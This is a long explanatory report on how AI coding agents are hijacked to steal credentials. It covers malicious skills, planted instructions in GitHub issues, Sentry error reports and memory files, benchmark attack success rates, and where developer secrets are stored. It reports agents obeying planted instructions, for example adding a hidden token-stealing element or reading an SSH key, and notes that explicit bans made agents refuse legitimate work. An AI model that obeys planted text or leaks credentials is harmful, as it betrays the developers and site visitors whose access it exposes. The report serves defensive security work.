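A skill can steal credentials with its own code. Chen and colleagues found one that offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. The agent only had to run the script. Li and colleagues note that the source code of a bundled script doesn't enter the model's context, so the model has no basis for judging what the script will do.

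A skill can also instruct the agent to steal credentials. One skill that Etteib and colleagues found was presented as a way to prepare a project for deployment. Its instructions were to collect the project's configuration files, including those with keys and passwords, and upload them to "team shared storage" without asking for approval. Another, presented as a stock analysis tool, opened no credential files but routed its requests through the attacker's server, which exposed any session tokens they contained.

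Most of the malicious skills found so far rely on code. Typically, the skill's text gets a program installed, and the program does the harm. Of the individual vulnerabilities that Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded, 84.2% were in the skills' main instruction files, which can contain commands that download and run programs. Of their 157 skills, 110 ran code from outside without trying to override the agent's instructions, and 16 tried to override the instructions without running outside code. The first group was far more likely to collect credentials. On ClawHub, 607 of Guo and colleagues' 703 skills told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, and only 12 aimed mainly at changing the agent's goals or behavior.

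However, attackers can steal credentials with instructions alone. Guo and colleagues generated their own malicious skills and had a real coding agent load them in a sandbox. Among the skills designed to steal credentials, 94.0% of the versions that used code worked, as did 89.4% of the versions that used only instructions. The researchers allowed up to three rounds of revision for each skill that failed, so these figures aren't ordinary attack success rates. They still suggest that instruction-only theft is rare because attackers have had little need for it, or because detectors miss it. When a language model read each skill in full, it caught 37% of the hidden credential-stealing skills that Etteib and colleagues had confirmed. It missed others because long stretches of harmless documentation surrounded the malicious part.

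A model that refuses suspicious requests may prevent credential theft that relies on the model following planted instructions, but not theft by a script whose contents it never reads. Stopping such a script requires limits on which files running programs can open and what data they can send.

### Skills that change after review

A skill's behavior can change after review, just as a tool's description can change after approval. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security demonstrated this with a skill whose files contained nothing malicious. The skill sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they added harmful instructions to that page after the skill had passed review. Li and colleagues report that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents and that none of the security scanners applied to the skill flagged it.

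Many legitimate skills depend on outside pages in the same way. The same researchers scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822 referred to at least one external source of instructions that users had no reason to trust would stay the same. Whoever controls such a page can change what the agent reads without editing the skill.

Removing a skill from a marketplace also leaves existing copies in place. Hosting platforms took down the July 2026 skill within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies remained in other repositories and on the computers of people who had installed it. A skill is a folder of files that the user copies, and the format has no way to recall those copies.

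### Issues, error reports and web pages

Text that an agent finds while working has the least formal authority, but almost anyone can write it. Even a well-intentioned skill can make such text more dangerous. Chen and colleagues found 437 skills that exposed credentials through careless programming. Of these, 237 showed no consistent leak in normal use but exposed a credential in at least one of three runs when they processed hostile content, such as a web page with a planted instruction. The most common mistake was printing secrets while debugging, which puts them into the agent's context.

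Injection attempts involving agents from several vendors led Microsoft to study automated GitHub workflows. In one attempt, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue. A maintainer who opened the issue in a browser would not have seen the comment, but the model received the raw text.

Another attempt targeted a copy of a major open-source documentation project. Its workflow used an agent to resolve new issues, and the agent could search and read files and propose changes. The attacker disguised the instructions as a feature request for diagnostic telemetry and spelled out each step. The agent found the right file and added a hidden element designed to send the session tokens of the website's visitors to the attacker. The theft would have worked only if a maintainer or an automated process had accepted the change and published the site. Microsoft believes the attacker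 was using the copy to test which instructions work.

These cases show real attempts, and in one of them an agent that complied, but Microsoft doesn't report that either attacker obtained a credential. The second also shows that the victim doesn't have to be the agent's user, since the visitors' tokens were the target. (The section "Why lists of sensitive paths leave gaps" covers the workflow secrets that Microsoft's own researchers extracted through Anthropic's GitHub Action.)

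Attackers can also plant instructions in error reports, which developers rarely think of as public. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that Tenet Security demonstrated through Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. An attacker can use the same key to submit a false report, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through an MCP server and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

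The agent can't tell whether a report came from a real crash, and following the advice in it looks like part of the task. Tenet says agents carried out the instructions even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. Muncaster's account doesn't include the number of attempts or a success rate for each agent. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with usable public keys. An attacker can use these keys to submit false reports, but fewer organizations may be vulnerable because the attack works only if someone there has connected an agent to Sentry.

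*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a similar risk in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting code and managing software projects. Hidden instructions there can lead a coding agent to use the developer's permissions to open sensitive data. In companies where colleagues have different levels of access, someone who can't open a restricted project may be able to leave such instructions for the agent of a colleague who can.

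### Instructions that remain in memory

Text from an issue or a web page normally leaves the context when the session ends, but an agent that stores notes for later sessions can keep a planted instruction in them. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of such agents, distinguishes between encountering a planted instruction, keeping it in memory, and later acting on it. An agent can encounter an instruction without storing it, or store it for a long time without obeying it.

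Instruction files in Claude Code and Codex are one form of memory, since the agent can update them as well as read them. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make an agent write malicious text from outside into these files, though they tried this only in early exploration and give no success rates. Malicious text may also get in when a developer pastes in a configuration from the internet or when malicious software edits the files. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated the latter with an npm package that changed Claude Code's memory files and affected every project on the computer. Anthropic has since closed that particular route.

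Gadgil and colleagues therefore started with the malicious rule already in place and measured how long it lasted. They gave the agent a programming task, then an unrelated request in a new session, then a similar programming task in a third. The table shows the results for the rule about the SSH key, with ten trials per model. The last column gives the persistence rate, the share of trials that ended with the rule still in the memory files.

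| Model | Obeyed in first task | Obeyed in later task | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Haiku 4.5 became less cautious over time. According to the researchers, the first task left a file with the key-reading lines in the project, which made the same lines look normal later. Its first-task rate was 60% here and 80% in the single-session test with the same setup, which shows how much results can vary with only ten trials.

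Opus 4.7 never obeyed the rule but always left it in the file. This protects only the current session, because a cheaper model will read the same rule if the developer switches to one or the agent hands it part of the work. The two GPT models usually replaced the rule with one against exposing secrets.

Planted text persisted more often when it looked less dangerous. The rule about installing an outdated package survived every trial with all four models. GPT-5.2 never ran the installation, but the researchers describe one case where it moved the instruction from the preferences file, which the agent reads only when it seems relevant, to AGENTS.md, which loads at the start of every session.

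Deleting a malicious skill or closing a malicious issue may not end an attack. Someone also has to check the agent's memory and instruction files for anything the attack left behind, including rules that the agent has moved or reworded.

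## How often agents follow planted instructions

A model can resist one planted instruction every time and obey another almost every time. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a planted rule to print an SSH key, but it followed one to install outdated software in nine trials out of ten. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had and which safeguards were on.

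### Why a web page can pass for the user

The roles a harness assigns to text reach the model as tags, which are special tokens around each passage. In principle, a command on a web page has no authority, because its tags mark it as tool output.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models don't reliably track the tags that mark where a passage came from. A model also infers the source from the passage's style, and when style and tag conflict, it tends to follow the style. It can therefore treat a command on a web page as a user's request because it sounds like one, which the researchers call role confusion.

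To measure this, the researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text in tags for five roles, including user and tool. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to text written in the style of a user. For one model, the classifier gave this text an average 99.7% probability of coming from the user when it was in user tags, and still gave the same kind of text 87.6% when the tags marked it as tool output.

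These readings also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation alone doesn't prove that role confusion causes attacks to succeed, but an experiment with chat models gives better evidence. When Ye and colleagues rewrote attack texts to remove the style of the imitated role while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

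If the account is right, a model can resist an attack for two reasons. It may identify the text as tool output, which should protect it whatever the text says. It may also recognize a familiar kind of attack, such as a request for a password file, but this gives no protection against an unfamiliar one. Ye and colleagues think current defenses rely mostly on recognizing familiar attacks. They cite earlier studies in which human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, almost always broke models that had near-perfect benchmark scores. Familiarity would also explain the uneven record of Opus 4.7, since theft of an SSH key is a standard example of an attack and an old software version is not.

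The researchers also tested an agent that could run shell commands. They asked it to summarize a web page on a computer that held an environment file, where projects often keep keys and passwords. The page hid a fake user request to send this file to an outside server, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent uploaded the file. The paper covers six OpenAI models. Across 100 attacks, gpt-oss-20b, a small model with downloadable weights, uploaded the file 26% of the time, and no other model exceeded 2%. A stronger variant of the attack raised the rates to between 56% and 70% for every model.

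Even if no attack succeeds in such a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If it were 3%, 100 independent runs would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The larger uncertainty is whether future attackers will write more effective instructions than those tested.

### Tests with a fixed set of attacks

The largest recent comparison across developers comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions. It worked with several model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to build a benchmark from attacks that contestants had written. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked well across different models, in 37 scenarios that cover coding, other tool use and control of a graphical desktop. The attacks aim at serious harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files.

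Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes Gray Swan's results. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Coding was one of the safer settings for Fable 5.1, with a 15-attempt rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.1% for desktop control.

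Gray Swan ran these tests itself, which makes them more independent than a developer's own. But Anthropic chose how to present the results, and it left out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions. It had a fair reason, since contestants tailor attacks to the models in front of them, and those models score worse than equally robust ones that weren't in the competitions. As a result, no model in the comparison faced attacks written specifically for it, though models might in real use.

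The safeguards also differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but with general classifiers that block dangerous content. It tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. The figures therefore don't compare the models alone, though the gap between Claude and its rivals is large enough that safeguards probably don't explain all of it.

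OpenAI's published rates come from its own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update gave average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In an indirect attack, the hostile text comes through a tool. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so Sol was roughly 75 times as likely to fail against an indirect attack. The indirect-attack averages cover several kinds of environment, so they aren't rates for coding. They also can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 against Claude, which was tested with different attacks.

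### Attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests how a model handles what people have already tried. Anthropic warns that such benchmarks can give a false sense of security. For coding, it also uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against the latest models, making 200 attempts at each.

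Gray Swan also developed a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows how both versions did against models with thinking enabled, which reason in writing before they act. Each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The number in parentheses is how many of the 40 scenarios the attacker succeeded in at least once. Anthropic's injection probes, a separate safeguard, check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

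| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes on | Newer attacker, no probes | Newer attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

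The attack success rate for Opus 5 without probes rose from under 3% to over 90% on the same scenarios because the attacker had improved. The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so a low one may soon be out of date. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment and found no successful attacks in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Seven months later, with the probes off, the newer version of Shade succeeded in at least 36 of the 40 coding scenarios against every model in the table.

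Against the newer attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt for Opus 5 by about four fifths, but 200 attempts were still enough for the attacker to succeed in all 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate matters more when the concern is a single poisoned page, while the number of scenarios broken matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

Anthropic regards the newer test as a stress test and doesn't expect such high rates in real use. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is later tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. This is a reasonable objection to treating 57% as a forecast. However, a real attacker can gain part of Shade's advantage by installing the same coding agent and practicing on it unobserved.

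Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant than Opus 5 without mentioning that some results were only similar. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1's successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the rates in the table are for a model one version behind.

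### The model and the product around it

The row for Fable 5.1 mostly reflects the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers flag requests that might help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests in place of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses in the test with the older attacker and handled about 64% of requests in the test with the newer one. Every successful attack in these two tests came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 with the older attacker and 2,826 with the newer one.

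Those zeros are encouraging, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered. It may have passed the more aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who selects Fable 5.1 gets the combined system. A safeguard against misuse by the user can therefore increase the risk of hijacking by passing the task to a model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded at about the same very low rate with either model, so the switch did no harm there.

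Claude Code now runs by default in auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. The coding tests in the table did not include the classifier. Anthropic did test auto mode with browser agents, in 110 environments with ten attempts each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode on. The coding rates may therefore overstate the risk in a default installation of Claude Code. But the browser attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practiced against auto mode itself might do better.

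Outside researchers found much higher rates for complete products. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied projects in which different teams or services control different parts of the software. A malicious part can plant instructions in the messages it returns to another team's coding agent. These attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. In a simple research harness with five different models, they succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%), so the products evidently stopped some attacks that the harness let through.

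The ten attacks in the study ranged from wasting computing resources to exposing information and altering the state of a project, so its success rates aren't rates for credential theft. When Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same malicious text at different points in its work, the success rate ranged from 2.2% to 97.8%. A company that tests its agent only with poisoned documents could measure a rate near the bottom of that range and conclude that the agent is safe.

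The researchers also tried adding warnings to the agents' instructions. General warnings made little difference. Explicit bans on particular operations stopped many attacks, but also made the agents refuse a considerable amount of legitimate work. Security tests should therefore include ordinary tasks, because a defense can lower the attack success rate while making an agent so restrictive that developers no longer find it useful.

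### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attempt to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). It is therefore accurate to say both that the system resists 99% of attempts and that most attackers who try 100 times succeed.

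Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong, especially over a long series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, gives about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

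The main reason is that the average combines situations with different success rates. If a certain kind of attack always works on one of 100 setups and never on the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, as in the example above. But an attacker who tries 100 times against one randomly chosen setup still has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack doesn't change whether it works on that setup. Real differences are less extreme, but they also make repeated attempts less effective than the average suggests.

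In the Shade results, successful attacks were concentrated in certain scenarios. The older attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had had that same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in only seven. Against Fable 5.1, the 9.26% success rate would have meant at least one success in practically all 40, but no attempt succeeded in nine of them. Finding out what the vulnerable scenarios have in common is more useful to a defender than lowering the average success rate a little further.

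Dependence between attempts can also favor the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed the next time, so the formula underestimates the danger. But a failed attempt may alert the victim and end the series early.

Many attackers will put a single text where many agents can find it, rather than repeatedly attack one target. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarizes the mail. Agents that use the same model and harness are likely to react similarly. Suppose 100 developers at a company have their agents read the same poisoned page, and each agent has a 1% chance of following it. On average, one agent complies, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one agent complies is about 63%. If they are positively correlated, that chance is lower,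 but a successful attack may steal credentials from many machines at once.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Wang and colleagues tested poisoned tool descriptions in MCPTox and concluded that more capable models are often easier to hijack. Some of Anthropic's coding results fit this pattern. With thinking on and no probes, the newer Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5, which is one tier below.

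Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were not tested under the same conditions. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 supplied 57% of the valid responses to requests for Opus 5 and none of those for Sonnet 5. This substitution doesn't explain all the successful attacks, since some of the newer attacker's successes were against Opus 5 itself. But when Anthropic switched on the probes, most of the difference between the two models disappeared, leaving 18.21% for Opus 5 and 15.76% for Sonnet 5.

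In other tests, by contrast, more capable models resisted attacks better. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the plain attack succeeded often against only one model, a small one. In "Bad Memory", the weaker model from each developer sometimes printed the SSH key, and the stronger one never did. Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5 and did better on Gray Swan's benchmark and against the newer Shade attacker.

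Reasoning also has no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models in MCPTox considerably more vulnerable. Against the newer Shade attacker, it cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the rate for Opus 5 was slightly higher with reasoning than without.

How well a model resists planted instructions probably depends more on what its developer trained it to resist than on its general ability. Some models that do well are neither the largest nor the most expensive. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best result from outside Anthropic came from a model in Google's lighter Flash line. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

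Ye and colleagues suspect that such training may still teach a model to recognize known attacks without teaching it to distinguish its user from a web page. The results for newer models can't confirm or rule this out, because a model that has learned the standard attacks would also score well on a benchmark built from them. After complying with a planted instruction, a more capable agent will usually need less help to find what the attacker wants.

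## Which credentials are targeted and where they are kept

The damage a hijacked coding agent can do depends largely on which credentials it can reach. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) describes how intruders search a system for insecurely stored secrets. Its subcategories include private keys and credentials found in files, command history and cloud metadata services. MITRE wrote the entry about human intruders and malware, but someone who plants instructions for an agent is after the same secrets.

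### Why credential files are easy to steal

Command-line tools have to find their credentials without help, so most look in a standard place named in their documentation. A thief who has never seen the computer can therefore guess where to look. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells software for finding exposed secrets, counted the file locations built into Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through infected software packages. The version whose source code its makers released in May 2026 searched 189 locations, and a version from August searched 469. Both totals combine locations for Linux, Windows and macOS, so the newer version checks at most 290 on any one computer.

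A planted instruction doesn't have to list where credentials are kept, because the agent can search for them, as it did when Liu, Zhao and colleagues told it to find cloud credentials. Intruders already use agents to find credentials without planting instructions, by giving the agent orders as its users. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the attackers who breached Mexican government systems told Claude Code to search for credentials. In another campaign, intruders used it to extract authentication certificates from configuration files.

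Many credential files are plain text because encrypting a file helps little if an unattended tool has to keep the decryption key on the same disk. A thief can sometimes use a copied file on another machine, according to MITRE ATT&CK, though some services also require a second factor or a connection from an approved network.

### What each kind lets a thief do

An SSH private key proves its owner's identity to remote servers. Anyone who steals it can log in to every server that accepts it, with the owner's rights. MITRE ATT&CK has a separate subcategory for private keys, which also covers keys that decrypt files or sign software. One of the malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues found offered secure credential backup and uploaded the user's private-key files.

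Private keys are also among the easier credentials to protect. The owner can encrypt a key with a passphrase, which a thief must guess or capture as the owner types it. A hardware device can hold the key so that software can use it but not copy it. However, while a key is unlocked for the owner's session, a hijacked agent may be able to log in with it without reading the key file.

Cloud credentials give access to rented computers, storage and databases. Depending on the credentials' permissions, a thief may be able to read customer data, delete backups or run machines at the owner's expense. The credentials can also give access to more secrets. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that a version of the Shai-Hulud worm used the cloud credentials it found to query the cloud provider's store of secrets.

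In July 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warned about a group that had stolen cloud tokens, SSH keys and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The group had inserted malware into widely used developer and security tools. The FBI advised victims to treat the stolen credentials as a lasting risk, because affiliated criminals are likely to use them long after the theft.

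A project environment file holds the settings a program needs to run. It may contain a database password, a key for a payment service and another for sending email, so a thief who gets this file can reach several services. In a well-run project, a developer's copy contains only test credentials. But test and production credentials can look exactly alike, and developers sometimes paste in a production password to investigate a fault and forget to remove it.

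A thief with a package-registry token can publish software in the owner's name. The first Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, did this. According to the network company Akamai, it stole a token for npm, listed every package the token gave access to, added malicious code to them and republished them. Everyone who installed the new versions then became a victim too.

A code-hosting token, such as one for GitHub, lets a thief read private repositories and, if it has write access, change them. It may also let the thief alter the automated jobs that build and release the software. *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials*, from it-daily, describes how a token from a developer's machine can give access to source code that contains cloud credentials, so a thief could reach more than the token's own permissions show.

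A model-provider key lets whoever holds it use a language model at the account owner's expense. A thief can use or resell that access until the owner notices the bill or reaches a spending limit. Some keys also give access to files stored in the account. Developers accidentally publish many of these keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 113,000 new keys for the model provider DeepSeek among the secrets found in 2025.

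### Credentials in the agent's own settings

A coding agent connected to outside services needs credentials for them. MITRE D3FEND's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that developers often keep these in a configuration file for convenience, although an encrypted store would protect them better. That one file can hold credentials for a database, a design tool, a monitoring service and a company's internal documents. Invariant Labs' demonstration on Cursor took the MCP settings and the SSH key, and the SANDWORM_MODE malware looked for a similar mix of keys and tokens.

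Setup guides for popular MCP servers encourage users to store credentials in settings files. GitGuardian found that the guides show users how to put an API key directly into the file, and that examples for the PostgreSQL database include the full address with username and password. In 2025, the company found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The count excludes settings files that never leave a laptop, but a hijacked agent may still be able to read those.

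GitGuardian's list of software newly targeted by the August 2026 worm begins with AI agents, including Cursor, Codex and Gemini. If this version runs with administrator rights, it also searches the files of every other user on the computer.

Connecting to a hosted MCP server moves the credential to someone else's machine, where it can still be stolen. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry that hosts such servers. The flaw exposed a single token that let them run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and gave access to the keys of thousands of customers.

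### Secrets outside credential files

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Developers often supply keys this way to keep them out of project files. Unless the harness removes these variables, the commands a coding agent runs inherit them. Installed skills inherit them too, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody approves the skills' access to each credential. MITRE ATT&CK records that Shai-Hulud collected keys from environment variables. It lists this under credentials in files, although the values are in a running program's memory.

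Command history files can hold credentials, though most people don't think of them that way. Linux and macOS shells record the commands a user types, usually the last 1,000. According to MITRE ATT&CK, users often type a password as part of a command, and the shell writes it to the history file when they log out. Skills can also expose credentials. Chen and colleagues found 77 that passed them through insecure channels such as command-line arguments, which other programs on the same machine may be able to read. Another skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every account can read on most Unix systems.

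Version-control systems preserve secrets that developers think they have deleted. Git stores earlier versions of a project, and an ordinary copy of a repository includes them. If a developer commits a password and deletes it the next day, the earlier version still contains it. SiliconANGLE reports that the Shai-Hulud variant used TruffleHog, a legitimate security scanner, to search this history along with source code and configuration files. Rewriting the history doesn't remove a secret from copies that other people have already made. After developers removed credentials from the skills that Chen and colleagues reported, they remained in more than 50 independent copies.

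Build servers, which test and release software automatically, need credentials to fetch private code, publish packages and deploy programs. They typically pass these credentials to a job when it starts, so an agent working inside the job may reach credentials that no developer has on a laptop. These credentials often belong to a whole team or product, so a theft then affects more than one person's access.

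A cloud metadata service is an address that a rented machine can query for information about itself. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, which reproduces the ATT&CK entry, explains that the response may include credentials and startup scripts containing more secrets. The service saves developers from storing a permanent key on the machine, and risk3sixty's *How to Use AWS Metadata Service* quotes Amazon's description of its credentials as temporary and frequently rotated. But programs on the machine can query the service, including commands run by an agent. A thief who keeps control of the agent can request new credentials when the old ones expire.

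Finally, an agent can find passwords in the services it connects to. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists document stores, code repositories, email, Slack and note-taking programs. In GitGuardian's 2025 data on leaks inside organizations, 28% of incidents involved only tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. The company rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. GitGuardian thinks people paste powerful credentials into these tools when trying to fix an urgent problem.

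### How many secrets are exposed

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The increase therefore reflects the growth in published code, with no sign that people became more careless.

The company found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. The internal figure is more relevant to coding agents, which do much of their work in those repositories. Developers tend to worry less about passwords in code hidden from outsiders, but an agent working on that code can read them.

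Coding agents may also add to the number of exposed credentials. In 2025, 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author contained a secret, about twice the average for public GitHub. The gap had closed by December. GitGuardian links this to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, but commit length also changed. Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other people's for much of the year, and no longer than theirs by the end. Longer commits have more room for a secret, so better model behavior may explain only part of the improvement.

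The best evidence about individual machines comes from GitGuardian's analysis of data stolen in November 2025, when a version of the worm called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of computers.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Machines | 6,943 |
| Build servers among them | 59% |
| Different secrets | 33,185 |
| Total copies of those secrets | 294,842 |
| Secrets still valid when tested | At least 3,760 |
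| Machines with more than 10 secrets | About 30% |
| Machines with more than 100 secrets | 5% |

GitHub tokens were the largest group of working credentials, with 1,071. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build output and tool caches. A developer who moves a secret out of one file may therefore still have several copies elsewhere on the machine.

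All of these machines had installed an infected package, and most were build servers, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop. GitGuardian considers the figures an underestimate because the worm didn't search agents' memory folders or code editors' caches. The number of valid secrets is also a minimum, because the company can't test every kind of credential.

More than 64% of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Replacing a credential often means updating every program that uses it, and many teams don't do it for fear of breaking something.

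### Six credentials on one laptop

A credential that security warnings rarely mention can still expose sensitive data. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of the OpenClaw agent. One was a token for Notion, a service for notes and documents, and it exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

Suppose a developer called Dana works for a company that sells appointment software to clinics, and she also maintains a free calendar library. Her laptop holds six credentials, which the company's security team ranks from most to least dangerous.

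| Rank | Credential and location | What it opens | Remaining lifetime | Time to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database password in the coding agent's MCP settings | All customer records, to read and change | No expiry | Two days |
| 2 | Package-registry token in a settings file | Releases of a library with 50,000 downloads a week | 60 days | Five minutes |
| 3 | Code-hosting token in an environment variable | 30 private repositories, to read and change | Nine months | Five minutes |
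| 4 | SSH private key with a strong passphrase | One test server | No expiry | Ten minutes |
| 5 | Model-provider key in a project environment file | Up to $200 of model use a month | No expiry | Five minutes |
| 6 | Cloud session token in a credential file | A test account without customer data | Six hours | One hour |

The thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or until someone notices the theft and the company finishes revoking the credential, whichever comes first.

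If the company notices the theft after ten days, the database password remains usable for twelve days, because four services share it and the team has to update them together. The cloud token expires after six hours, before anyone notices. The registry and code-hosting tokens remain usable for just over ten days because their expiry dates are too far away to help, which is the main argument for credentials that last only hours.

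The ranking depends on more than time. The registry token takes five minutes to revoke, but a thief can publish a malicious version of the library in a few minutes, and revoking the token doesn't remove that version from computers where it's already installed. A security team that gives more weight to harm outside the company might reasonably rank this token first.

The code-hosting token's rank is provisional. If the history of any of the 30 repositories contains a working production key, anyone with the token could also use that key, and the token could rank first. The team can't know whether there is such a key without searching the repositories.

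The database password ranks first on Dana's laptop because of what it gives access to and how long it takes to replace. She added it months ago so that the agent could help with one slow query, and nobody has reviewed it since. The SSH key ranks fourth and the cloud token last, though most people would think of those two first. On another laptop, an SSH key without a passphrase might give access to every production server and rank first.

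The team can reduce this risk by giving the agent its own database account, one that can read only the tables it needs and that the company can disable without affecting the other services. The registry token would then be the most dangerous credential on the laptop.

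## How stolen contents leave the machine

When a coding agent opens the settings file that holds Dana's database password, the file's contents become part of the context, and the harness sends the whole context to the model provider with every call. The password therefore leaves her laptop whether the agent had a good reason to open the file or was following a planted instruction. Exfiltration is a second disclosure, to an outsider, and requires a further step.

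### What the provider and the transcript receive

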